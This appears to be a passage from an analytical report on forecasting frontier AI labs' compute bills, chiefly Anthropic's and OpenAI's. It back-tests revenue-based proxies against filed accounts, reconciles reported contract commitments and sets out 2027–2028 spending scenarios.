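If the leaked $4.1 billion is right, R&D and internal use took about 58% of the bill in the second half of 2025. That share is between the 52% and 66% that Tom's Hardware estimated for the half-years on either side, so the leak is plausible.

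The leaked gross margin of 40% for 2025 passes a similar check. The filing gives a margin after serving costs of 12% for the first half of 2025 and 85% for the first half of 2026. A 40% margin for all of 2025 would require about 49% in the second half, which is between those two figures. For 2024, DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025) repeats the leaked margin of minus 94%, which implies that serving customers cost about $0.75 billion, or 31% of the compute bill. The remaining 69% is an upper limit on the R&D share, since it includes any free use of Claude.

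Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that only about 25% of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers. This is consistent with the maximum of 27% that Tom's Hardware calculated for the first half of 2026, but it may not be independent confirmation, because later press reports of the split may rest on the filing itself.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 came within 1% of the $13 billion it had planned. Its compute spending is harder to check because the available figures may not cover the same purchases. The press put its cloud spending at $16.3 billion, while the accounts summarised by Cape Fear Advisors show roughly $17 billion paid to Microsoft, about 4% more.

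The growth in spending is less certain than its level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) projected that OpenAI would spend more than $15 billion in 2025, around three times as much as in 2024, which implies about $5 billion for 2024. Epoch AI later used $6.8 billion for 2024, and growth fell to 2.4 times. Its estimate for 2025 had hardly changed, so most of the fall came from the revision to 2024. No public accounts for 2024 show which figure is right.

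### The models in 2026

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute. In the first half of 2025, it earned $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on compute. The models were fitted to Anthropic's annual accounts without these half-year figures, although one of those annual accounts includes the first half of 2025.

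The fixed-ratio model multiplies 2026 revenue by the 2025 ratio of compute to revenue. The elasticity model and the 4.1-fold growth model start from the compute bill for the same period a year earlier. The last model uses only the leaked annual totals, which grew 2.7-fold. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Model | First half | Error | Third quarter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, k = 1.60 | 26.0 | +191% | 27.1 | +175% |
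| Elasticity of 0.60 | 11.3 | +27% | 9.2 | −7% |
| Growth of 4.1 times | 9.6 | +7% | 8.4 | −15% |
| Growth of 2.7 times, from leaks | 7.0 | −22% | 5.0 | −49% |
| Actual | 8.95 | | 9.86 | |

Only the last model is a true forecast. The others rely on accounts that nobody outside Anthropic had at the start of 2026, and the first two also use the actual revenue for 2026. Their results show how well each relation held, but not how accurate a forecast made at the time would have been.

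Compute spending fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026), so an estimate that held the ratio fixed would have been too high. Capacity bought in advance and cheaper serving both lowered the ratio. Updating it more often would have helped, but not reliably. Using the ratio from the first quarter of 2026 gives a third-quarter compute bill 23% too high, and using the one from the second quarter gives a bill 17% too low.

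Revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026 and compute grew 3.8-fold, which implies an elasticity of compute with respect to revenue of 0.51. The elasticity for the third quarter was 0.63. The estimate of 0.60 was therefore much closer to both figures than its very wide confidence interval gave reason to expect. The first-half forecast was too high because most of the capacity was already fixed when demand surged. In the third quarter, short-term rentals pushed the compute bill above the forecast.

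The forecast that assumed growth of 4.1 times was only 4% too low for the nine months as a whole, but this was partly luck. The 4.1 is a two-year average, and many forecasters would have used the more recent growth of 3.0 times. Also, without the $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, that quarter's forecast would have been 73% too high.

**Growth of 2.7 times.** This forecast needs a way to split a year in two. If spending grows by a constant percentage and multiplies by g each year, the second half of a year costs √g times as much as the first. The first half's share of the year is then 1 / (1 + √g), so:

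next year's first half = B × g / (1 + √g)

B is the latest year's total. With the leaked figures, B is 6.8 and g is 2.72, and the forecast is $7.0 billion. With the accounts' totals, B is 7.33 and g is 3.0, and the forecast is $8.1 billion, 10% below the actual bill. Measured in logarithms, the leaks caused almost 60% of the error. A mistake in the latest total changes both the level and the growth rate, so each 1% error in B moves the forecast by about 1.7% here.

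The rest of the error came from growth speeding up. By the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill was 4.8 times what it had been a year earlier, a much faster increase than either estimate of the previous year's growth.

A forecaster who assumes constant growth still has to choose a growth rate and a starting point. The accounts alone support growth of 3.0 or 4.1 times, and the starting point can be the whole of 2025 or its first half. The four combinations give forecasts for the first half of 2026 of $7.0, $8.1, $9.6 and $10.0 billion, so choosing one after seeing the published figure does not test the method.

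### The same test without hindsight

A fair test of the revenue models also requires a revenue forecast made at the time. DonanımHaber cites a Reuters report from October 2025 that Anthropic was on course for a run rate of $9 billion at the end of that year and aimed for $20–26 billion in 2026. Smooth growth from $9 billion to the middle of that range gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $4.1 billion for the third quarter. Actual revenue was about three times as high in the first half and about four times as high in the third quarter.

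In the leaked data for 2025, compute spending was 1.51 times revenue. If 2024 revenue was $500 million, the middle of the range reported in the press, the data imply an elasticity of 0.46. The elasticity model below starts from the leaked 2025 totals and applies the forecast change in annualized revenue. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Model, using data available on 1 January 2026 | First half | Error | Third quarter | Error |
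|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, k = 1.51 | 8.7 | −3% | 6.1 | −38% |
| Growth of 2.7 times | 7.0 | −22% | 5.0 | −49% |
| Elasticity of 0.46 | 5.2 | −42% | 3.0 | −69% |

The models ranked in the opposite order when they used the data available in January instead of the filed figures. The fixed ratio, which was by far the worst with the filed figures, became the best and came within 3% of the first-half bill. The revenue forecast was about a third of the true figure and the ratio was nearly three times too high, so the two errors almost cancelled. By the third quarter they offset each other less well.

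Other forecasters also underestimated Anthropic's revenue. Early in 2026, Epoch AI extended a trend of tenfold yearly growth, called this an aggressive way to forecast, and noted that growth since July 2025 had slowed to sevenfold. Tenfold growth from $9 billion gives a run rate of about $23 billion at the end of May, roughly half the $47 billion that MediaPost reports for around that time. Epoch AI's caution was still reasonable, since very fast growth usually slows.

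Some financial series are much easier to forecast. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' combined capex would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter. The actual total was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Because that forecast covered several companies together and was made halfway through the quarter, it is little evidence that a similar trend would predict one lab's compute spending a year ahead.

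Results from one lab in one exceptional year are not enough to rank the methods. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) describes the period as nine of the greatest months of revenue growth in business history for Anthropic and OpenAI. The models' errors would have been different in a year of ordinary growth. If Anthropic's revenue had only met its target, the fixed ratio might have been inaccurate even in the first half. The two periods in the tables also share most of their contracts and customers, so they are closer to one test than two.

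With so few tests, it is hard to tell whether one method is better than another or just lucky. If two methods are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning any single comparison and about a 3% chance of winning five independent comparisons in a row. With one comparison per lab per year, five comparisons would take five years for one lab or one year for five labs.

### Leaving out one lab at a time

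With data from several labs, a forecaster can also leave out one lab, fit the model to the others, predict the omitted lab's spending, and repeat this for each lab. This shows whether the relation carries over to labs that don't publish their spending, the labs for which a proxy is usually needed.

Four labs have usable figures for 2025. The table shows their revenue and compute bills as yearly rates, in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come from its filing, OpenAI's combine audited revenue with reported cloud spending, and the Chinese labs' come from Epoch AI's breakdown of their prospectuses. Each lab's prediction comes from a log-linear model fitted to the other three.

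| Lab left out | Revenue | Actual compute | Predicted compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4,585 | 7,330 | 7,390 | +1% |
| OpenAI | 13,070 | 16,300 | 15,450 | −5% |
| MiniMax | 71 | 240 | 460 | +90% |
| Z.ai | 54 | 384 | 194 | −49% |

The apparently strong results for the two large labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on having a similar lab in the data. When either is left out, the line still passes close to the other. If both are left out, only MiniMax and Z.ai remain. Z.ai had less revenue than MiniMax but spent more on compute, so the line slopes steeply downwards and predicts that Anthropic spends less than $200,000 a year on compute. A forecaster should therefore test the method by leaving out groups of similar labs as well as single ones.

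A relation that holds between labs may also fail for one lab over time. The line fitted to all four labs in 2025 has an elasticity of 0.74. It gives a compute bill of $15.7 billion when applied to Anthropic's actual revenue in the first half of 2026, which is 75% too high. Differences in compute between large and small labs in one year are weak evidence of how quickly a lab can add compute when its revenue jumps.

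### Which labs publish accounts

The labs whose accounts can be used to test estimates aren't a random sample. MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic published detailed figures because they sold shares to the public. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, and Understanding AI expects it to list in the new year. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab may never publish separate accounts.

Companies prefer to list when their figures look good, which can considerably bias a proxy based on listed labs. Suppose labs typically spend $1 on compute per dollar of revenue, and about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of two of that. If only the half that spend the least per dollar of revenue are listed, the typical listed lab spends about 57 cents and the typical unlisted lab about $1.74. A forecaster who applies the listed labs' ratio to unlisted labs will underestimate their spending by a factor of about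 three.

The real sample doesn't fit this story perfectly. MiniMax spent about $3.40 on compute per dollar of revenue before listing, and Z.ai about $7.10, so investors will sometimes accept very high spending. But Anthropic's case does fit. In 2024 it spent about $6.30 per dollar of revenue and had no public accounts. It confidentially submitted its prospectus in June 2026, during a quarter in which its revenue more than doubled and it made its first operating profit. Forecasters can now test their methods in much more detail on an unusually good period for Anthropic than on an ordinary one.

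A company that lists after an exceptional quarter will often have a more normal one next, because exceptional quarters are rare. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and its operating profit turned into a loss. The slowdown may have had specific causes, but some reversal is likely after any listing, so extending the prospectus figures in a straight line is risky.

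Labs funded by a parent company are the hardest to represent in these tests. Their spending on compute may depend on the profits of an advertising business rather than on sales of AI, and accounts from independent labs cannot test that relation. OpenAI's filing will help test estimates for other independent labs, especially if it separates compute from other costs and covers several years.

### When a proxy is adequate

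A proxy needs to meet three conditions before anyone relies on it:

1. **The relation held outside the data used to fit it.** This means later periods for the same lab, and other labs if the proxy will stand in for a lab without accounts.
2. **It beat constant growth**, with both methods using data from the same date.
3. **Its typical error is smaller than the margin the question allows.** For a question about a threshold, the margin is the distance between the estimate and the threshold, measured as a logarithm.

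The results for Anthropic show that all three conditions matter. With data available in January 2026, the fixed ratio was more accurate than constant growth in both periods. But Anthropic spent 55 cents on compute per dollar of revenue instead of $1.51, so the model would have badly overestimated compute spending if the revenue forecast had been correct.

Forecasts using an elasticity of 0.60 were close to what Anthropic's later accounts implied, but slightly less accurate than constant growth when both used filed figures. Their average error over the two periods was a factor of 1.17, compared with 1.12 for constant growth of 4.1 times. With the leaked data, they were much less accurate than constant growth. On this evidence, knowing Anthropic's revenue did not improve a forecast of its compute bill, although a single year can't show that it never will.

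The margin needed between an estimate and a threshold depends on the question. The growth forecast from leaked totals was off by an average factor of about 1.6 over the two periods. Its estimate of $7.0 billion for the first half of 2026 was enough to conclude that Anthropic would spend more than $4 billion, since the estimate is 1.75 times that threshold. It wasn't enough to determine whether the bill would exceed $8 billion, which is only 1.14 times the estimate. The forecast suggested it wouldn't, but the actual bill was $8.95 billion. A question about a single training run needs a much wider margin, because errors in the estimated shares of the bill add to the error in the total.

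## Forecasting several years ahead from contracts, plans and financing

The back-tests looked no more than nine months ahead. Over several years, small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to large differences in the forecast. Anthropic's compute bill was $7.33 billion in 2025. Growth of 3.0 times a year gives $22 billion for 2026, and growth of 4.1 times gives $30 billion. By 2028, the same two rates give $198 billion and $505 billion.

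The growth rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Revenue growth is usually expected to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and eventually to 20–30%, as products mature and the easy technical gains run out (You and Bye). If a lab's spending grew threefold, then twofold, then 50%, it would be 9 times as high after three years, rather than 27 times at a steady threefold rate. Past data can't show when such a slowdown will begin.

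Forecasting more than about a year ahead requires evidence about future spending. Signed contracts set a minimum for the compute bill, company plans suggest a central estimate, and financing and chip supply each limit how high the bill can go.

### Adding up Anthropic's contracts

In autumn 2026, published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments ranged from about $500 billion to $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

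| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters in September, from the confidential draft | The least Anthropic expected to spend over a decade |
| About $476 billion | The six cloud agreements named in the October filing, added up | A mixture of minimums and upper limits |
| $782–807 billion | Press tallies of all the deals named in October | The cloud agreements, chip leases and estimates for deals without a fixed price |
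| $895.4 billion | Amended filing of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Amended filing of 10 November | The same, updated |

The press tallies are easy to reconstruct from the contracts Tom's Hardware lists. The cloud agreements with Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda come to $476 billion. Leases of Google-designed chips through Broadcom add $161 billion, further Google chips for delivery from 2028 add as much as $150 billion, and an AMD supply deal adds about $20 billion. The total is $807 billion, the same as the upper limit MarketWatch published.

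Anthropic's own total is higher even though it leaves out the last two items, which have no fixed dollar amount. Without them, the tally is $637 billion, or about $646 billion after later increases in the Google and Microsoft minimums. If Anthropic counted each contract at its stated amount, the other $255 billion in its total must come from agreements missing from the press tallies. These are most likely long data-centre leases, because Anthropic expects payments until 2045 and none of the named contracts with a stated end date runs past 2036. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has begun leasing chips separately from the buildings that house them.

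The $518 billion figure is older and covers a shorter period. IBTimes UK warns against treating it as interchangeable with the later tallies, because the reporting basis also differs. But some of the increase since then is real. Purchase commitments, which exclude leases, were about $266 billion in June. By the end of September they were about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

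Anthropic could avoid part of the total. Reuters reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or would owe it even if it didn't use the capacity. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion (24%) of the later $895.4 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. The SpaceX contracts would account for more than half of that at their upper limit of $120.5 billion. Another $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a building lease in time.

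### Spreading a total over years

To turn a multi-year contract into yearly bills, a forecaster needs to know when the capacity arrives. If the price per unit of capacity is constant, then:

bill in year t = contract total × (capacity-months in year t / capacity-months in the whole contract)

A capacity-month is one unit of capacity in service for one month. Suppose a lab signs a five-year, $60 billion contract. The supplier delivers four equal batches of chips at six-month intervals, from the middle of year 1 to the start of year 3.

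| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-months | 6 | 30 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Bill, $ billion | 2 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Even average, $ billion | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The even average is six times too high in the first year and 25% too low in each of the last three.

Outsiders rarely have a full delivery schedule, but Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and $449.3 billion due from 2031 to 2045.

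| Period | Payments due, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Dividing $900.9 billion evenly over the whole period gives $47 billion a year, which is too low until 2030 and too high afterwards. An average can also be too high at first. Tom's Hardware got $103 billion a year by spreading most of the five largest deals evenly over their terms and counting SpaceX at its full monthly rate. That is nearly 50% more than everything due in the first twelve months, because much of the capacity hasn't arrived and, as Tom's Hardware notes, payments will rise with delivery.

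The $70.7 billion is 3.3 times Anthropic's compute bill for the previous twelve months, which was about $22 billion. Contracts alone therefore suggest very fast growth for another year. Anthropic could spend somewhat less, because it can give notice on the SpaceX contracts early in 2027. After the 90-day notice periods, it could stop paying between about May and July, saving roughly $9–16 billion by the end of September. That would lower the minimum for the year to $55–61 billion, still at least two and a half times the previous year's bill.

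Over a longer period, the flexible contracts matter more. If Anthropic paid none of the $213.8 billion in those contracts, and all of it had been due before 2031, it would still owe about $238 billion by the end of 2030, or $56 billion a year. Even that total depends on suppliers delivering on time and Anthropic staying solvent.

### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI has no public filing, so forecasts for it rely more on its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion before share-based pay, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. Spread evenly over the year, the planned spending would be $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 60% of those costs.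 The plan is therefore plausible, but the results don't confirm it.

The figures for later years are harder to reconcile. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives compute totals of $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with the planned $50 billion, spending would have to grow by about 57% a year and would reach $123 billion in 2028. But Galileo Research's *Anthropic investment memo* (2026), a second-hand source for another Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI projected $121 billion for training alone that year, which would leave almost nothing for serving customers.

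Both figures could be right if the $750 billion counts only contracts OpenAI has already signed, or if OpenAI changed its plans between the two reports. A forecaster who can't confirm either explanation should not combine the figures. If training made up 60% of compute spending, $121 billion for training would imply a total of about $200 billion in 2028, which OpenAI would reach by doubling its spending in both 2027 and 2028.

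OpenAI's capacity plan gives another estimate of its 2027 spending. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it was paying about $12.8 billion a year per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that price, 12 gigawatts would cost $154 billion a year by the end of 2027. If spending grows smoothly to that rate and totals the planned $50 billion in 2026, it would total around $120 billion in 2027.

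Plans for the coming year have been fairly accurate so far. Projections of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 spending were both within about 10% of the figures that came out later. Longer plans go out of date quickly. Galileo Research says Anthropic's training costs were due to peak at about $30 billion a year. If even half of the $70.7 billion now due within twelve months goes to R&D, R&D spending will be about $35 billion, already above that peak, although "training costs" may exclude some research.

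Executives also disagree publicly about how much to buy, and their remarks can hint at revisions. Kim quotes Dario Amodei as saying in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", and argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and will suffer for it. The $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity Anthropic used in the third quarter and the growth in its commitments since then both support this argument.

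### A forecast from April 2025

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within three years. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), includes dated predictions of what the leading lab would spend on compute. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be that lab.

He expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading lab's share of it to grow about 1.5-fold. Multiplying the two, the lab's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year. Each dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much computing power every year, so the lab's spending would grow about 2.4-fold.

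The supplement has two sets of spending figures, one in its table of costs and revenue and one in its table of how the lab uses its compute. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Cost table | Usage table | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 12.5 | 16.3, reported |
| 2026 | 40 | 30 | About 50, planned |
| 2027 | 100 | 120 | About 120, implied by its capacity plan |

The cost table was within 2% for 2025, and the usage table was 23% too low. If OpenAI spends what it plans in 2026, the cost table will be 20% too low and the usage table 40% too low. Only 2025 is complete, and its actual figure comes from press reports, but the forecast has been fairly accurate given how long ago it was made.

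Extending the past trend would have produced a much worse forecast. Dean estimated that OpenAI's compute spending had grown 11- to 22-fold a year between 2022 and 2024. At those rates, the $5.4 billion he started from would have grown to $59–119 billion in 2025, four to seven times the reported figure. His forecast was better because he based it on how many chips the industry could make and how large a share one lab could get.

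His supply forecasts were too low. He forecast a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold. He also forecast data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026, when the actual rate is approaching $1 trillion. He didn't anticipate that one lab would lead in revenue and another in compute. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and will probably exceed the $45 billion he forecast for the leading lab's revenue that year. But its compute bill for the year will be around $30 billion, compared with the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend. Applying his forecast to the lab with the most revenue would therefore have overestimated its compute bill.

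### Whether investors will pay

Labs can sign contracts faster than suppliers can pay for the equipment. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. In August 2026, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders had agreed to before Anthropic's revenue surged.

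Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. This schedule gives a rough guide to when Anthropic will start paying for the capacity.

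The interest rates show how lenders judged the risk:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First senior part | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Second senior part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers losses on the senior debt up to $29 billion. The junior lenders have no such protection and are repaid last, but still lent $4.5 billion. They charge 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the second part of the senior debt. Some of that gap compensates them for being repaid last, so Broadcom's support is worth at most 2.75 points there. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year, or about a tenth of the principal due each year if the company repays the whole debt evenly over five years. Losing the guarantee would make such a deal more expensive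 but still affordable, provided that enough lenders were willing to take the risk.

Five data-centre projects account for the other $15.2 billion. They will provide 1.43 gigawatts to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, because a lab only has to commit to paying rent, and suppliers that benefit from the sale will back that commitment.

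The main weakness in this argument is the jump in scale. Broadcom and its partners describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion for chips and about $210 billion for buildings, together eighteen times the debt that Epoch AI traced. The terms of that debt were also not especially generous, as lenders to Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, charge 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI attributes this rate to risks such as construction delays.

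The guarantors' own finances have become tighter too. Understanding AI reports that capex now exceeds cash from operations at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, which is a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by about 92 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $9 billion), according to Dagens PS. AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle have sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026. Google's guarantees are worth less to a lender if the same downturn would hurt Anthropic, Fluidstack and Google together, though these figures don't mean that Google can't honour them.

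OpenAI has already met some resistance from investors. It hoped to raise $30 billion in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It raised $11 billion. At the third quarter's rate, its operating losses are about $44 billion a year, so the $122 billion round it closed in March would cover less than three years of losses, even if none of it had been spent.

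Anthropic is in a stronger position. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and a $14.8 billion credit line, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). The public share sale brought in about $79 billion more before fees, for a total of around $226 billion. Half of its committed payments fall after 2030, although some reports compare the full commitments with the cash in hand and find them nearly seven times as large. To pay the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, Anthropic needs another $225 billion from customers after other costs, or $53 billion a year. The $26 billion of shares it sold privately alongside the listing would cut that to about $47 billion a year. In the third quarter, revenue minus all cash costs other than compute was running at about $45 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore almost meet its existing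 contracts until 2030 without growing, although it would use up its reserves.

Financing is therefore unlikely to stop Anthropic's bill from rising in 2027. It could limit OpenAI's spending sooner, and both labs' spending by 2028 if each new round of construction needs several times as much debt as the last.

### How long the leading labs can outgrow the industry

A lab can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of them. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together have 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so they grow a third faster than the whole. Their share after t years is:

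share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The next table follows the example year by year. The last column gives the growth that remains for everyone else.

| Years from the start | The two labs' share | Growth in everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

The labs would double their share in about two and a half years and reach 100% after five and a half. The limit would probably take effect earlier. In the fifth year, the compute available for all other uses of AI chips, including Google's and Meta's advertising systems, would grow by only 28%, after more than doubling every year before that. The companies that depend on those uses would bid up the price of chips long before accepting such a slowdown.

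The result depends heavily on how fast supply grows. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock of computing power grew at that rate and the labs still quadrupled theirs each year, the labs' share would double in a year and a half and reach 100% in under three and a half years.

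Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require total AI capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI starts from capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the labs' compute would keep growing, because even flat capex adds chips each year, but its growth rate would fall towards the industry's. Access to electricity could limit growth further. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres.

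### Three scenarios for Anthropic

Combining the three kinds of evidence gives a forecast of Anthropic's compute bill. The forecast uses years ending in September, to match how Anthropic reports what it owes. It starts from a spending rate of $40 billion a year, You's rounded figure for the third quarter of 2026.

The **low** scenario is the contract floor. Anthropic ends the SpaceX contracts as soon as it can, saving about $12 billion in the first year, and signs nothing new. All its other conditional contracts also end after that year. It then pays $58 billion in the first year and an average of $55 billion a year until the end of 2030.

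Anthropic hasn't published a spending target, so the **central** scenario uses the payment schedule instead. If the annual rate of payments starts at $40 billion and rises linearly, it has to reach about $101 billion by September 2027 for the year's payments to total $70.7 billion. A slower linear rise after that, set to match the $381 billion due by the end of 2030, gives $106 billion for the second year. To allow for contracts not yet signed, the scenario adds $10 billion of short-term capacity in the first year and 25% in the second. Both additions are judgements.

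The **high** scenario takes the fourfold growth trend or the supply ceiling, whichever is lower. The ceiling assumes the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt, which builds 26 gigawatts a year. If Anthropic gets a third of that capacity and each gigawatt costs it $12.8 billion a year, its annual spending rate can rise by $112 billion each year. A third is a generous share for one lab, since the two labs in Epoch AI's example together take 30% of new capacity in the first year and 40% in the second.

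| Compute bill, $ billion | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2026 (actual) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Year to September 2027 | 58 | 81 | 87 |
| Year to September 2028 | 55 | 133 | 208 |

The first year's range is narrow because existing contracts cover most of that year's spending. In the second year the high figure is nearly four times the low one, and extrapolating the trend without a ceiling would have given $347 billion. The range has no stated probability. It is best read as a set of conditions, any of which a forecaster can replace when a new filing appears. The payments due in the next twelve months are the most useful figure to update, since they show how much each new contract will soon add to spending.

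Anthropic could afford the high scenario with its present resources even if its revenue didn't grow, but its suppliers would need up to about $670 billion for the equipment and buildings. That is thirteen times the debt in Epoch AI's case study. If lenders refused, the bill would be closer to the central scenario. A construction delay could affect the bill differently, because Anthropic leases some chips and buildings under separate contracts and might have to pay for one while waiting for the other.

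### When training pauses but the bill continues

These scenarios describe spending on all compute, and spending on training can change while that total stays the same. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 over safety concerns. A pause like this frees the chips but doesn't end the contracts for them. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon, for example, require minimum payments regardless of use, and Nscale charges Anthropic for delivered capacity whether or not Anthropic uses it.

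A lab might have a compute bill of $1 billion a week, of which $100 million normally goes to final training runs. If it stopped those runs for ten weeks, its spending on final training that year would fall by 19%, from $5.2 billion to $4.2 billion, but its total bill would still be $52 billion. A forecaster who multiplied that bill by the usual 10% share would overestimate spending on final training by 24%.

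The lab would probably use the freed chips for something else, such as serving customers who had been waiting for capacity. Revenue could then rise during a pause in training and mislead a forecaster who relied on it. If the lab left the chips idle, revenue and the bill might both stay the same, and the forecaster couldn't detect the pause from either.

A long pause would eventually reduce the bill as well, but how quickly would depend on the contracts. Anthropic could leave the SpaceX agreements within months, but its minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036. A lab could also order less new capacity, but with lead times of a year or more, this would not affect its spending until long after training had resumed.
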